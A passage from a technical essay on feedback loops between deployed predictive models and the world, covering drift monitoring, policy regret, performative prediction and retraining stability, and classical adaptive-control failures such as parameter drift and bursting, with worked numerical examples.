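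These results support the claim that the two sources of movement add up. They are weaker evidence about the size of the effect, because Zaichyk estimated α from the simulations themselves. They also do not test the threshold between η and k. In the first simulation the push depended on the size of the estimate, and in the second the program normalised and clipped the feedback step, so a larger error did not produce a proportionately larger push, which makes both simulations more like the lorry example than the queue example.

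A third experiment tested which variables a monitor should track when it can't measure the whole distribution. A linear model predicted unit prices in a public dataset of US sales, and its predictions altered the prices, quantities and costs in the next round of data. Each monitor sorted the sales into a few categories and measured how far the proportions moved. When a monitor used only the model's predictions, the movement it measured had a rank correlation of about 0.27 with the change in the model's loss. The best monitors, which also used features such as order quantity and sales channel, reached 0.62 to 0.64. More detail did not always help, since over whole runs the monitor most closely associated with the loss changes left out unit cost, which the feedback affected directly.

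Zaichyk proves that a fixed summary of the data cannot move further than the data. A large movement in the summary is therefore evidence of drift, but a small one does not rule drift out, because the summary may leave out the features that changed.

### Predictable performance can still be poor

The theorem bounds how predictable a system's performance is, but that performance can be predictably bad. If a travel-time estimate is always 40 minutes out in an otherwise unchanging town, its recorded error equals its error at the next step. In the first simulation, the learner used a running average, which gives each new observation a weight of 1/t, so by step 2,000 its update rate was only 0.0005. A running average therefore follows a moving mean poorly, but the changes in the learner's loss still varied systematically with the budget.

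The theorem also assumes smooth, local change. The distribution has to stay in a region where small movements cause proportionate changes in expected loss and small actions have nearly linear effects. Individual observations may jump, but the theorem does not cover a sudden change of regime, such as the opening of a new bridge, unless an analyst treats the periods before and after it separately.

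The budget also does not determine whether the loop will settle. In the queue example with η = 0.1 and k = 0.09, the long-run movement is 0.1 per step. At k = 0.11, the movement has no limit, and the world eventually leaves the region where the theorem applies. The budget measures the movement the loop produces, but predicting that movement requires knowing how the world responds to errors.

### Regret when actions have later costs

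A model can follow all of these movements and still lead the optimiser to cause harm. Suppose the highway and the back road share a bridge. The trip takes 20 minutes by the highway and 22 by the back road. But using the highway route brings heavy lorries across the bridge. The damage adds five minutes to both routes the next day, and then a crew repairs it.

An app always chooses the highway, and each trip takes 25 minutes. On any of those days, the back road would have taken 27 minutes, so the app's dynamic regret is zero. If the app had always chosen the back road, each trip would have taken 22 minutes. Policy regret accounts for how the world would have responded, so it is three minutes per day.

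The two measures conflict here. An app that always chooses the back road has no policy regret compared with either fixed choice, but it has a dynamic regret of two minutes per day, because the highway would have taken only 20 minutes on any single day. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether low policy regret implies low ordinary regret, which it does not in this town. A perfectly accurate model of today's travel times would also lead the app to the wrong choice, because the delay caused by choosing the highway appears tomorrow.

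Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, explain why ordinary regret is flawed when losses depend on past actions. Let f<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t</sub>) be the loss at step t after the actions x<sub>1</sub> to x<sub>t</sub>. To judge an alternative action y<sub>t</sub>, ordinary regret uses f<sub>t</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>, …, x<sub>t−1</sub>, y<sub>t</sub>), which keeps the learner's real history and changes only the latest action. Dynamic regret does this at every step. The comparison is impossible to realise, because it has the world respond to one series of actions while the learner takes another. Policy regret uses f<sub>t</sub>(y<sub>1</sub>, …, y<sub>t</sub>), which replaces the whole history.

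An algorithm can even keep its ordinary regret low by causing harm. Arora and colleagues describe one that finds an action after which every option has the maximum loss, then keeps repeating that action. Its regret stops growing because every alternative is now just as bad. An app that made both roads equally bad would also stop accumulating regret.

### When a learner can recover from its own effects

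Policy regret is a better measure, but no algorithm can keep it low in every world. Arora and colleagues prove this by considering any learner and any action y that it might choose first, with probability p. They construct a world where every later loss is 1 if the first action was y, and 0 otherwise. The learner's expected loss over T steps is p(T − 1), while always choosing another action would give a loss of zero. With two possible actions, one has a probability of at least a half, so using that action as y gives the learner an expected loss of at least 1/2 at every step after the first. Its ordinary regret is still zero, because all actions have the same loss at any given step.

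Faster updating would not help, because the damage is done before the learner has any data. The result applies to worlds where actions have permanent effects, and it does not show that most real worlds are like this. But some real actions do have permanent effects, and a learner that has to try every action once will sometimes take them.

Recovery is possible if past actions eventually stop affecting the loss. Suppose each loss depends only on the current action and the h actions before it. Arora and colleagues take an ordinary learning algorithm and make it repeat each chosen action for a batch of b steps, with b greater than h. The algorithm then receives the batch's average loss as a single observation. Losses in the first h steps of a batch may still depend on actions from the previous batch, but after that they match the losses of a constant policy.

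If the original algorithm has regret R(J) after J decisions, the new policy regret, compared with the best constant action, is at most

b R(T/b) + Th/b + b

Longer batches reduce the contamination from earlier actions, which is the middle term, but give the algorithm fewer decisions to learn from. For an algorithm with R(J) of order √J, the best batch length is of order T<sup>1/3</sup> and the policy regret is of order T<sup>2/3</sup>. With T = 1,000,000, h = 1 and constants set to one, batches of 100 steps give a bound of about 0.02 per step. If effects last for 50 steps (h = 50), the same batches give 0.51, and batches of about 2,150 steps give 0.07. On the shared bridge, the method would try each road for several days at a time. The highway would average nearly 25 minutes and the back road close to 22, so the app would detect the delayed harm without a model of the bridge.

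The higher rate is mostly unavoidable. *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir, 2013) gives the example of an investor too small to move the market, who faces an ordinary learning problem in which regret of order √T is achievable. The paper then adds a fixed penalty for every change of action. In its hardest case, the losses of two actions follow the same random walk, except that one is always lower by T<sup>−1/3</sup>. A learner that sees only the loss of its chosen action needs about T<sup>2/3</sup> switches to detect this difference. The regret is of order T<sup>2/3</sup> whether the learner takes the penalties for those switches or avoids them and risks losing T<sup>−1/3</sup> at each of the T steps.

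Seeing the loss of every action does not always remove the problem. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove the same lower bound for a learner with this full information if the losses can depend on the previous two actions. Their proofs assume that the range of losses can drift over time. Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013) show in *Bandits with Switching Costs* that T<sup>2/3</sup> is the best achievable rate, up to logarithmic factors, for learners that see only the losses of the actions they take in a world with bounded memory.

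Many effects fade gradually, with no fixed cut-off. *Online Convex Optimization with Unbounded Memory* (Kumar, Dean and Kleinberg, 2022) summarises the total influence of past decisions on present losses in one number, H. For convex losses, it proves that policy regret of order √(HT) over T rounds is achievable and that no algorithm can do better in the worst case. A hundredfold increase in H therefore raises the regret tenfold. Because the regret depends on total influence, effects that last forever are tolerable if they shrink fast enough.

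These results compare the learner with a constant choice, which is a weak standard if the world also drifts for outside reasons. *Non-stationary Online Learning with Memory and Non-stochastic Control* (2021) defines dynamic policy regret, which compares the learner with a changing sequence of choices and counts the effect of each choice on later losses. Bounds on this regret usually grow with how far the comparison sequence moves, as they do for ordinary dynamic regret.

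The bounded-memory results don't cover lorries that permanently wear the highway, because the effects never fade. Thirty lorries per step add 0.3 minutes to the trip at each step, so after 100 steps the highway is 30 minutes slower than it would have been without them. With η = 0.2, the app's estimate is only 4 minutes behind, so the model keeps track of the road even though the optimiser keeps damaging it.

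## Whether repeated retraining settles down

When a deployed model changes the data it has to predict, its developers usually retrain it on the new data and deploy the result, which changes the data again. The same cycle occurs when new language models learn from text that older ones wrote. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of whether this cycle ever produces a model that further retraining would not change, and how well that model performs.

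The basic version assumes that deploying a model m always produces the same data distribution D(m), regardless of which models were deployed before.

### Stable and optimal models

Let R(m′, m) be the expected loss of model m′ on the data that model m produces. Model m is performatively stable if no other model fits m's data better:

R(m, m) ≤ R(m′, m) for every m′

Retraining a stable model returns the same model. Model m is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data that the other model would itself produce:

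R(m, m) ≤ R(m′, m′) for every m′

A developer can check stability with data from a single model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) points out that checking optimality also requires considering how the world would respond to every other model.

A model can be both stable and optimal. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a travel-time forecast that depends on the weather. Suppose rain adds 10 minutes to a trip, but each extra minute in the forecast keeps enough drivers away to save half a minute. The stable forecast, which is also optimal, adds about 6.7 minutes for rain, because having fewer drivers on the road saves the other 3.3.

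The stable and optimal models differ in an example from Perdomo and colleagues. A model forecasts an event with probability ½ + m for one type of case and ½ − m for another. The true probabilities are ½ + (0.2 + 0.2m) and ½ − (0.2 + 0.2m), so a more extreme forecast makes the outcome more predictable. The stable model has m = 0.25 and correctly forecasts 75% and 25%. The optimal model has m = 1/3 and forecasts 83% where the true probability is only 77%, but its squared error is slightly lower, 0.183 compared with 0.188, because its more extreme forecasts push the outcomes closer to certainty. A developer who minimises loss over all of a model's effects may therefore end up with a model whose stated probabilities are further from the true ones and which makes people easier to predict.

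If the loss is curved enough and the world responds only weakly to the model, stable and optimal models are close together. Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between them is at most proportional to the sensitivity s. Without these conditions, a stable model can have the highest loss of any model. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, report that earlier researchers constructed such cases.

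### When full retraining converges

Full retraining means finding the best model for the current data in every round. Perdomo and colleagues proved that it converges under three conditions. The loss must be strongly convex, meaning that its slope changes by at least μ for each unit of change in the model. The loss must also be smooth, meaning that a one-unit change in a data point or in the model changes the slope by at most β. And moving the model by one unit must move the data distribution by at most s in earth mover's distance, which is the smallest average distance that the data points have to travel to turn one distribution into the other.

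These numbers combine into ρ = sβ/μ. If ρ is less than 1, retraining converges to a unique stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most ρ.

The proof compares two models that are one unit apart. Their data distributions differ by at most s, so the slopes of their losses at any given point differ by at most sβ. Retraining moves each model to the point where the slope is zero. Since the slope changes by at least μ per unit, these two points are at most sβ/μ apart. When ρ is below 1, every round brings any two models closer, and the Banach fixed-point theorem guarantees that they approach the same limit.

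Convergence slows sharply near the threshold. If each round multiplies the distance by exactly ρ, reducing it from 10 to 0.01 takes 10 rounds at ρ = 0.5, 66 at ρ = 0.9 and 688 at ρ = 0.99.

Perdomo and colleagues also show that dropping any of the conditions can make retraining fail. Suppose the loss is the target multiplied by the model's one parameter, which must lie between −1 and 1, and the target is s times the deployed parameter. This loss is a straight line, so the best parameter is always at one end of the range. Retraining from any point except zero makes the parameter jump between −1 and 1 forever, however small s is. A developer can add curvature by penalising large parameters. But in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) warn that a penalty strong enough to guarantee convergence may eliminate the meaningful equilibria.

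Perdomo and colleagues tested retraining in a simulation based on credit records of 18,357 people, 45% of whom had defaulted. A logistic regression model predicted default from ten features. Simulated applicants then changed three of them, including their number of open credit lines, to lower their predicted risk. The changes did not affect whether they would default. The easier these changes were to make, the higher the sensitivity. Retraining converged within a few rounds at low sensitivity but diverged at high sensitivity. In a version with two features, the model swung back and forth.

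The simulation also included runs that took one gradient step per round instead of retraining fully. These converged at low sensitivities even though none of them met the condition under which the paper proves convergence, so a system can settle without meeting it. The applicants' responses came from a formula, so the simulation does not show how sensitive real applicants are.

### Overshoot and self-reinforcement

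The theorem covers only the size of the response, but its direction also matters. To see why, suppose the model is a single number m and the target of prediction is c + sm, where s is now positive if the target moves in the same direction as the model and negative if it moves the opposite way. The travel forecast in the first section has a target of 36 − 0.5m, so s is −0.5 and the stable forecast is 24 minutes.

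The stable model is m* = c/(1 − s). At update rate η, the model changes as follows:

m(t+1) = m(t) + η(c + sm(t) − m(t))

Each update therefore multiplies the distance from m* by

1 − η(1 − s)

The model converges if this factor lies between −1 and 1. Full retraining has η = 1, which makes the factor equal to s.

Suppose drivers respond four times as strongly, so the target is 72 − 2m and s is −2. The stable forecast is still 24 minutes. If the first forecast is 23 minutes, full retraining gives forecasts of 26, 20, 32 and 8 minutes. At η = 0.5, the forecasts are 24.5, 23.75 and about 24.1. The forecasts converge at any rate below 2/3, and without noise a rate of 1/3 reaches 24 minutes in one step.

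Now take the lender whose high interest rates make borrowers more likely to default. Let the default rate be 1.1m − 0.5, in percentage points, so that s is 1.1 and the stable forecast is 5%. A forecast of 6% produces a default rate of 6.1%, so full retraining raises the forecast to 6.1%, then 6.21%, then 6.33%. A lower update rate slows this rise but doesn't stop it.

| Response s | Update rate η | Factor per update | Distance from the stable model |
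|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | −2 | Doubles with each swing |
| −2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | Halves with each swing |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | Halves at each update |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.95 | Halves about every 14 updates |
| 1.1 | 1 | 1.1 | Doubles about every 7 updates |
| 1.1 | 0.1 | 1.01 | Doubles about every 70 updates |

Slow updating fixes overshoot, because a small enough step can't carry the model far past the stable point, but it doesn't fix self-reinforcement. When s is greater than 1, each step towards the target pushes the target away by more than the length of the step, so the model diverges at any positive update rate. A low rate still gives people longer to notice the problem.

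In the queue example, where each minute of error added k minutes of queue, a fast enough model could keep up. Here an error of one unit moves the model by η and the target by ηs, so the feedback strength k is ηs. Raising the update rate η therefore speeds up the model and the target in the same proportion.

The lender's forecast errors may be too small to reveal the runaway. When the forecast reaches 15%, three times the stable value, the actual default rate is 16%, so the forecast is only one percentage point too low. In general, the tracking error is the distance from the stable model multiplied by s − 1. Once the response flattens, as it did for the queue, the forecast could settle at a new stable point where it is accurate but far more borrowers default.

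Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove more generally that when the magnitude of s is at least μ/β, in some cases no positive step size lets gradient descent reach the stable model. The lender is one such case, since half the squared error has μ = β = 1. The travel forecast with s = −2 is also over the threshold, but it converges at η = 0.5.

With many parameters, a matrix S replaces s. If the response is linear and every eigenvalue of S has a real part below 1, retraining settles down when the update rate is small enough. So a single self-reinforcing combination of parameters, with a real eigenvalue above 1, is enough to make the model diverge.

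### Deploying often or rarely

Real data arrive gradually, so developers have to decide how much to collect before they release a new model. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues compare greedy deployment, which releases a new model after every gradient step, with lazy deployment, which takes many steps on data collected under the current model before releasing the next one.

Greedy and lazy deployment both converge to the stable model if s is below μ/β and the loss meets the earlier conditions. After k greedy deployments, the error bound is of order 1/k, the same rate as in a world that doesn't respond to the model. Lazy deployment can achieve a bound of order 1/k<sup>α</sup> for any positive α, but it has to collect about k<sup>1.1α</sup> samples after the k-th deployment. With constants set to one, reaching an error of 0.0001 takes 10,000 greedy deployments with one sample each, or 100 lazy deployments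 with roughly 800,000 samples in total if α = 2. In experiments on synthetic data and simulated strategic behaviour, greedy deployment generally did better when the world responded weakly, and lazy deployment did better when the response was stronger.

Above the threshold, lazy deployment can bring back overshoot, because stability depends on how much of the gap to its target the model closes between deployments. Suppose s is −2 and each update closes a tenth of the gap. If the developer deploys after every update, the distance from the stable model shrinks by 30% each time. If the developer makes ten updates while the old model stays deployed, the new model closes 65% of the gap to a target that will move as soon as it is released. The distance then shrinks by only about 5% per deployment, and each new model lands on the opposite side of the stable model from the last. With eleven updates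 between deployments, the swings grow.

### Populations that respond gradually

People often take time to respond to a model, and what they do next may depend on what they have already done. In *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2022) therefore let the new data distribution depend on both the deployed model and the previous distribution. In one version, the population moves a fixed fraction of the way towards its full response in each round. Another version divides people into groups that get information at different speeds. The first group responds to the current model, the second to the previous one, and so on. The slower groups may be adapting to criteria that a bank, for example, has already dropped.

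Brown and colleagues prove that full retraining can still converge to a model and a distribution that no longer change. Convergence requires the world to respond less strongly to the model than in a world without memory. In their example, the next target is 1 + aθ + am, where θ is the current target and m is the model. Full retraining sets m equal to θ, so the next target is 1 + 2aθ, and retraining converges only if a is below 1/2. If the target depended on the model alone, retraining would converge for any a below 1.

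The limit is lower because the response builds up over time. Raising the model by one unit raises the target by a in the first round, by a further a² in the second, and by a total of a/(1 − a) in the long run. At a = 0.6, the sensitivity measured after one round is 0.6, but the eventual sensitivity is 1.5. A developer who relied on the first measurement would wrongly conclude that retraining was safe.

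As a precaution, a developer might wait for the population to settle before each retraining. Brown and colleagues prove that, under similar conditions, this policy also converges. If δ is the distance from equilibrium that the developer will accept, their bound on the number of rounds grows with the square of log(1/δ), compared with log(1/δ) for retraining every round. When groups respond at different speeds, waiting takes a similar number of rounds but fewer retrainings, which saves money if training is expensive.

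Waiting for people to respond fully before retraining can also do harm. Suppose the full response is s = −2 but people move only halfway towards it each round. Retraining every round then multiplies the distance from equilibrium by −0.5, as if the model were updating at half speed. If the developer waits for the full response, the factor is −2 and the forecasts diverge.

Unlike a gradual response, a fixed delay can make retraining less stable. If everyone reacts fully, but to the model from the previous round, the highest safe update rate at s = −2 falls from 2/3 to 1/2. The traffic jams in Krall and colleagues' work had a similar cause, since drivers were acting on old reports.

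### When the stable model moves

Outside events can move the equilibrium while the model is still approaching it. Suppose c rises by d at every step. If the updates would converge without drift, the tracking error settles at

d/(η(1 − s))

and the distance between the model and the current stable model settles at

d/(η(1 − s)²)

The table uses d = 0.5 and η = 0.2, as in the snowfall example.

| Response s | Tracking error | Distance from the stable model |
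|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| −0.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 25 | 250 |

A response that opposes the model reduces the lag, as long as the update rate is low enough to avoid overshoot. A reinforcing response increases the lag because it weakens the pull towards equilibrium and makes the equilibrium itself move faster. At s = 0.9, the equilibrium moves ten times as fast as c.

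Cutler and colleagues extend their analysis of drift to equilibria that move in this way, provided the world responds weakly enough. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), Lee and Zrnic consider data that come partly from the world's response to the model and partly from an outside source that changes over time. Their regret bound for lazy deployment adds the total movement of the stable model to the regret from learning. The bound guarantees vanishing average regret only when the stable model's average movement also vanishes.

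### Finding a stable model, or a mixture of models

Anagnostides and colleagues prove that if ρ is greater than 1, finding a stable model by any method, not just retraining, is PPAD-hard, which means it is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. Researchers know of no efficient algorithm for that problem and doubt that one exists. The result holds even when the loss is half the squared error and the target responds linearly to the model. For a tolerance of 0.001, hard cases already exist at ρ of about 1.07.

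This is a worst-case result for models with many parameters, whose values must stay within set limits. The lender's stable forecast is easy to find despite the self-reinforcement. Anyone who knows that c is −0.5 and s is 1.1 can divide c by 1 − s, which is −0.1, and get 5%.

Sometimes no stable model exists. This can happen when people act on whether a prediction crosses a cutoff, because a tiny change in the model can then cause a large change in outcomes. Farina and Perdomo give the example of Wisconsin public schools, which offer extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. They cite evidence that the actual graduation rate jumps at that cutoff.

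Farina and Perdomo avoid both problems by letting the developer choose a model at random for each prediction. People respond to the model that made their prediction. Such a mixture of models is stable if no single model would have a lower average loss on the data that the mixture produces.

Their theorem applies to any learning algorithm whose regret against the best fixed model in hindsight grows more slowly than time. If the algorithm deploys T models, an equal mixture of them is stable to within the algorithm's regret divided by T. The theorem makes no assumption about how people respond to the models, because standard regret guarantees hold even when an opponent chooses each loss after seeing the model. The average loss of the T models is the loss of the mixture, apart from sampling errors that average out to zero.

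With constants set to one, gradient descent on a convex loss gives a mixture of models that is stable to within 1.5/√T after T deployments. Reaching 0.01 takes 22,500 deployments, whereas a large platform may manage only a few dozen a year. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) reduces the number to about n log(1/ε) for a model with n parameters and a tolerance of ε, ignoring smaller factors. Its algorithm uses the data from each deployment to rule out a large part of the remaining range of models, then calculates how much weight each deployed model should get. With ten parameters and a tolerance of 0.01, this comes to about 46 deployments. At the same tolerance, a model with more than about 5,000 parameters would need more deployments than gradient descent, so the algorithm saves deployments for small models that need high precision.

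If ρ is at most 1 and the loss meets the earlier conditions, averaging the parameters of the mixture this algorithm finds gives a single stable model, even at ρ = 1, where retraining can fail. However, the general guarantee for mixtures requires a convex loss, and neural networks usually have non-convex ones. Farina and Perdomo show that for one non-convex loss, every mixture falls short of stability by at least 1/4.

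### A stable mixture can still predict badly

Suppose drivers leaving a concert can take the main road or a back road, and an app forecasts the chance that the back road will jam. If the forecast is above 50%, everyone avoids the back road and it stays clear. If the forecast is 50% or lower, everyone takes it and it jams. If the app retrains each night on the previous night alone, it alternates between forecasts of 0% and 100% and is completely wrong every time. Perdomo and colleagues use the same pattern, in an example that isn't about traffic, to show that a stable model doesn't always exist.

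If the app now retrains on all past nights, starting from a forecast of 50%, its forecasts are 50%, 100%, 50%, 67%, 50%, 60% and so on, approaching 50%. The road jams every other night. An equal mixture of these forecasts becomes more and more stable, because when half the nights have jams, no constant forecast beats 50%. Yet each forecast misses the outcome by about half, giving a squared error of about 1/4, and gives drivers almost no information. No other forecast would do better, because drivers respond to any forecast in a way that makes it miss by at least half.

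The error becomes avoidable if we change the example slightly, so that drivers distrust any forecast below 5% and stay off the back road on those nights. A forecast of 0% would then be right every time. The app that retrains on all past nights still produces the same forecasts, all of them 50% or higher, and its mixture is just as stable. It never finds the accurate forecast because it never tries a low one. Farina and Perdomo extend their guarantee to worlds whose behaviour depends on every past model, but they still judge alternatives on the data that the deployed models produced. Policy regret would instead count the jams that a different forecast could have prevented.

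## What adaptive control learned about identifying a system while steering it

An adaptive controller sends commands to a piece of equipment, which control engineers call the plant, while repeatedly re-estimating how the plant responds. Like the concert app, it gets data only on the commands it tries. By the end of the 1970s, engineers had proofs that such control loops are stable, but within a few years they also had simulations in which the loops failed.

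### The adaptive loop

Suppose a pump has to keep the water in a tank at a fixed level. Let y be the height of the water above the target and u the pump setting, which is negative when the pump removes water. The level follows

y(t+1) = a y(t) + b u(t) + noise

Here a is the share of a deviation that would remain if the pump did nothing, and b is the strength of the pump. In the real tank both are 1, but the controller doesn't know this. It repeats four steps:

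1. It estimates a and b from past levels and pump settings, usually by least squares, which means choosing the values with the smallest sum of squared prediction errors.
2. It computes the setting that would bring the next level to the target if the estimates â and b̂ were exact: u = −(â/b̂) y.
3. It applies this setting and measures the new level.
4. It adds the measurement to its data and estimates again.

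If the water is 2 cm too high and the estimates are 1 and 0.8, the controller sets u to −2.5. The model predicts a deviation of zero, but the real deviation is −0.5 cm plus noise. The controller acts as if its estimates were exact, which engineers call certainty equivalence. They call a controller that combines certainty equivalence with least squares a self-tuning regulator.

The half-centimetre miss equals the model's prediction error, as every miss does, because the controller picks the action whose predicted outcome is the target. A model error that affects the output therefore also shows up in the data. *Adaptive Control for General Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Li, 2026) builds on this identity and proves that, for a plant with fixed unknown parameters, the average squared miss falls to the variance of the noise, the lowest level any controller can reach, even if the estimates never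 approach the true parameters. The theorem covers many nonlinear models, including common neural networks. If the model leaves out a small part of the plant's behaviour, the loop stays stable but some extra error remains.

The theorem requires the designer to know a bounded set that contains the true parameters. Li shows why with a plant whose next output equals the input, except that near one unknown output level the plant also subtracts up to twice the current output. That level is 0, the output starts at 1 and the target is 0, so an input of 0 would reach the target in one step. But suppose the controller guesses at every step that the unknown level is the current output. No earlier output was near that level, so each guess fits all past data perfectly and is an exact least-squares solution. The controller then sets the input to twice the current output to cancel a subtraction that doesn't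 happen, and the output goes to 2, 4, 8 and so on.

### What the classical proofs assumed

The proofs of the 1970s also assumed that the designer knew the plant's structure. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, found the same restrictive assumption in all of them. In continuous time, the designer had to know the plant's relative degree, which roughly measures how gradually the output starts to respond to a sudden input. In digital systems, the designer had to know the delay, which had to be a whole number of sampling periods. The proofs also assumed a known upper limit on the plant's complexity. The textbook *Adaptive Control* (2024) adds that the designer must know the sign of the plant's response. For the tank, this means knowing whether a positive setting adds water or removes it. Estimates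 converged to the true parameters only if the inputs varied enough.

Physical equipment violates the assumption about structure. A pump takes a moment to speed up, pipes flex, and sensors respond late. A model that omits these fast effects can be accurate for slow commands but badly wrong for rapid ones. According to Rohrs and colleagues, the proofs required a response that never lags its input by more than a quarter of a cycle, but models of real systems predict lag very inaccurately at high frequencies.

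### Parameters that drift until the loop fails

Rohrs and colleagues simulated this plant:

2/(s + 1) × 229/(s² + 30s + 229)

In this notation, each factor describes how one part of the plant turns its input into an output. The part on the left doubles its input and takes about a second to respond. The other part passes slow signals through unchanged and responds about fifteen times as fast, and the controller's model leaves it out. The controller sets

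u = p r − q y

where r is the reference, the signal it is told to follow, and p and q are the parameters it adjusts. If the fast part did not exist, p = 1.5 and q = 1 would make the plant respond exactly as the designer wanted. The simulations started nearby, at p = 1.14 and q = 0.65, where the loop is stable.

In one run, the reference was r = 0.3 + 1.85 sin 16.1t. At that frequency the plant lags by half a cycle, so each correction arrives with the wrong sign and strengthens the swing it should oppose. Within 20 seconds, the parameters and output grew until the loop became unstable. A slightly larger sine wave at about half the frequency caused no instability.

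A slower failure did not depend on a special frequency. The reference was constant at 2, and the measured output included a small disturbance, 0.5 sin 8t. The output seemed to settle into a steady ripple, but q kept drifting for minutes until the loop became unstable.

q could drift unnoticed because, with a constant reference, the average output is right whenever p = q + 0.5, so p = 1.5 with q = 1 does as well as p = 10.5 with q = 10. Any positive q is also stable according to the controller's model, but the real plant becomes unstable once q exceeds about 17.

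The update rule causes this drift. It multiplies the measured output by the output error and accumulates the product. The measured output is the target plus the error, so the product contains the square of the error, which is never negative. A disturbance of any frequency therefore pushes q in the same direction. If the error swings between −0.5 and 0.5, q rises by about 0.06 per second and would take more than four minutes to reach 17. Halving the disturbance makes the drift four times slower. Rohrs and colleagues likewise found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains in the output, so filtering the disturbance only delays the failure.

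In an earlier version of the 1985 paper, Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983) concluded that existing adaptive algorithms could not be serious practical alternatives to other methods. In the 1985 paper, they instead advised using these algorithms only where a safety net, such as a known stable backup controller, could guarantee control.

In a commentary published with the 1985 paper, the control engineer Karl Johan Åström gave another explanation. A constant reference determines only one parameter, but the controller was adjusting two, so many pairs of values along a curve fitted the data, and disturbances moved the estimates along that curve. A sine wave of suitable frequency and size determines both parameters. Engineers call an input persistently exciting if it varies in enough ways, for as long as the system runs, to determine all the parameters. Both explanations account for the simulations,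 but they imply different remedies, and Åström's implies that choosing better signals can prevent the failure.

### How good control causes bursts of bad control

A controller that works well holds the output still, and a still output carries little information about the plant. Åström, in *Bursting Phenomena in Adaptive Control*, gives a simple example in which the model leaves out a constant:

y(t+1) = 1.5 y(t) + 0.9 + u(t)

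The model assumes y(t+1) = m y(t) + u(t), and the controller aims for an output of 1 by setting u(t) = 1 − m y(t). While the output stays at 1, the estimate settles at m = 2.4, because 2.4 × 1 equals 1.5 × 1 + 0.9. Every prediction is then right and the output is on target, but m is 0.9 above its true value of 1.5.

The parameter error matters once the output moves, because each step then multiplies a small deviation by roughly 1.5 − 2.4 = −0.9. The deviation changes sign every step and shrinks by only about 10%. A larger constant increases the parameter error. At the update rate Åström uses, the calm state becomes unstable if the constant exceeds about 0.95.

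The output then swings more and more widely. These swings provide data on how the plant behaves at other levels, which pulls m back towards 1.5 and restores control. Once the output is calm again, a steeper slope and an added constant fit the data equally well, and m climbs back to the value at which the loop fails. Engineers use the term "bursting" for this cycle of long calm and brief failure.

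The update rate η in the earlier threshold between η and k depends on the data. An update rule corrects a parameter only to the extent that the parameter's error changes a prediction. During calm operation, the effective η for some combinations of parameters falls almost to zero, while the world's response to the error can stay as strong as before. The model starts learning fast enough only after the error has grown enough to disturb the output. The navigation app with the unvisited back road was stuck in the calm phase of this cycle.

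Noise can also produce bursts. Åström considers an output that returns to zero at a randomly fluctuating rate, as happens when sensor noise gets into the controller's parameters. If v is the variance of these fluctuations per unit of time, the average squared output is proportional to 1/(2 − v). At v = 1 it is twice as large as without fluctuations, at v = 1.9 twenty times as large, and at v = 2 infinite. The output still spends most of its time near zero, so a long quiet record is weak evidence that such a loop is safe.

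### Why a model fitted under one controller can mislead about another

Suppose the tank's controller always sets u = −0.5y. The level then follows

y(t+1) = (a − 0.5b) y(t) + noise

so the data reveal only that a − 0.5b equals 0.5. The true values, a = b = 1, satisfy this equation. So do a = 0.6 and b = 0.2, which describe a tank that partly corrects itself and a weak pump. As long as the controller stays the same, both models predict equally well, however much data it collects.

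They lead to very different controllers. Under the wrong model, u = −3y would bring the water straight to the target. In the real tank, it turns a deviation of 1 cm into −2 cm, then 4 cm, then −8 cm. *Failures of Adaptive Control Theory and their Resolution* (Anderson, 2005) includes this problem among the field's main failures. An identified model is valid only for a restricted range of controllers, so a change computed by an adaptive algorithm may itself cause instability.

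A smaller change would be safer and would also show which model is right. If the controller moves from u = −0.5y to u = −0.6y, the wrong model predicts that 48% of each deviation will remain, but only 40% does. The tank stays stable, and the new data give a second equation, a − 0.6b = 0.4. The two equations have only one solution, a = b = 1.

The "windsurfer" approach, named after the way people learn to windsurf, turns this into a procedure. *An H1 algorithm for the windsurfer approach to adaptive robust control* (Dehghani, Lanzon and Anderson, 2004) describes it as a series of controller designs that gradually widen the bandwidth, the range of frequencies to which the loop responds. The early designs respond only to slow signals, for which a simple model is adequate. Each later design goes a little beyond the range that the previous data covered.

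Small changes to the controller take longer to learn from. In the tank, estimating b with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 16,000 observations under each of the controllers −0.5y and −0.6y, but about 1,900 under each of −0.5y and −0.8y. If the pump is wearing out, it may change noticeably before the smaller change has produced enough data.

### Other remedies and what they cost

*A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) divides the field's responses to disturbances and unmodelled dynamics into two groups. One adds a correction to the update rule, and the other keeps the rule but requires persistent excitation.

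A designer can create excitation by adding a small random signal to each command. Suppose the tank's controller has the right parameters and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 cm. If the added signal typically moves the water by 0.1 cm, estimating b to within 0.1 takes about 10,000 steps. If it moves the water by 0.3 cm, the estimate takes about 1,100 steps, but each step adds nine times as much squared error. The total extra squared error is about 100 cm² either way, so the designer can choose only how quickly to incur it. If the pump keeps changing, the controller has to keep adding the signal, which keeps adding error.

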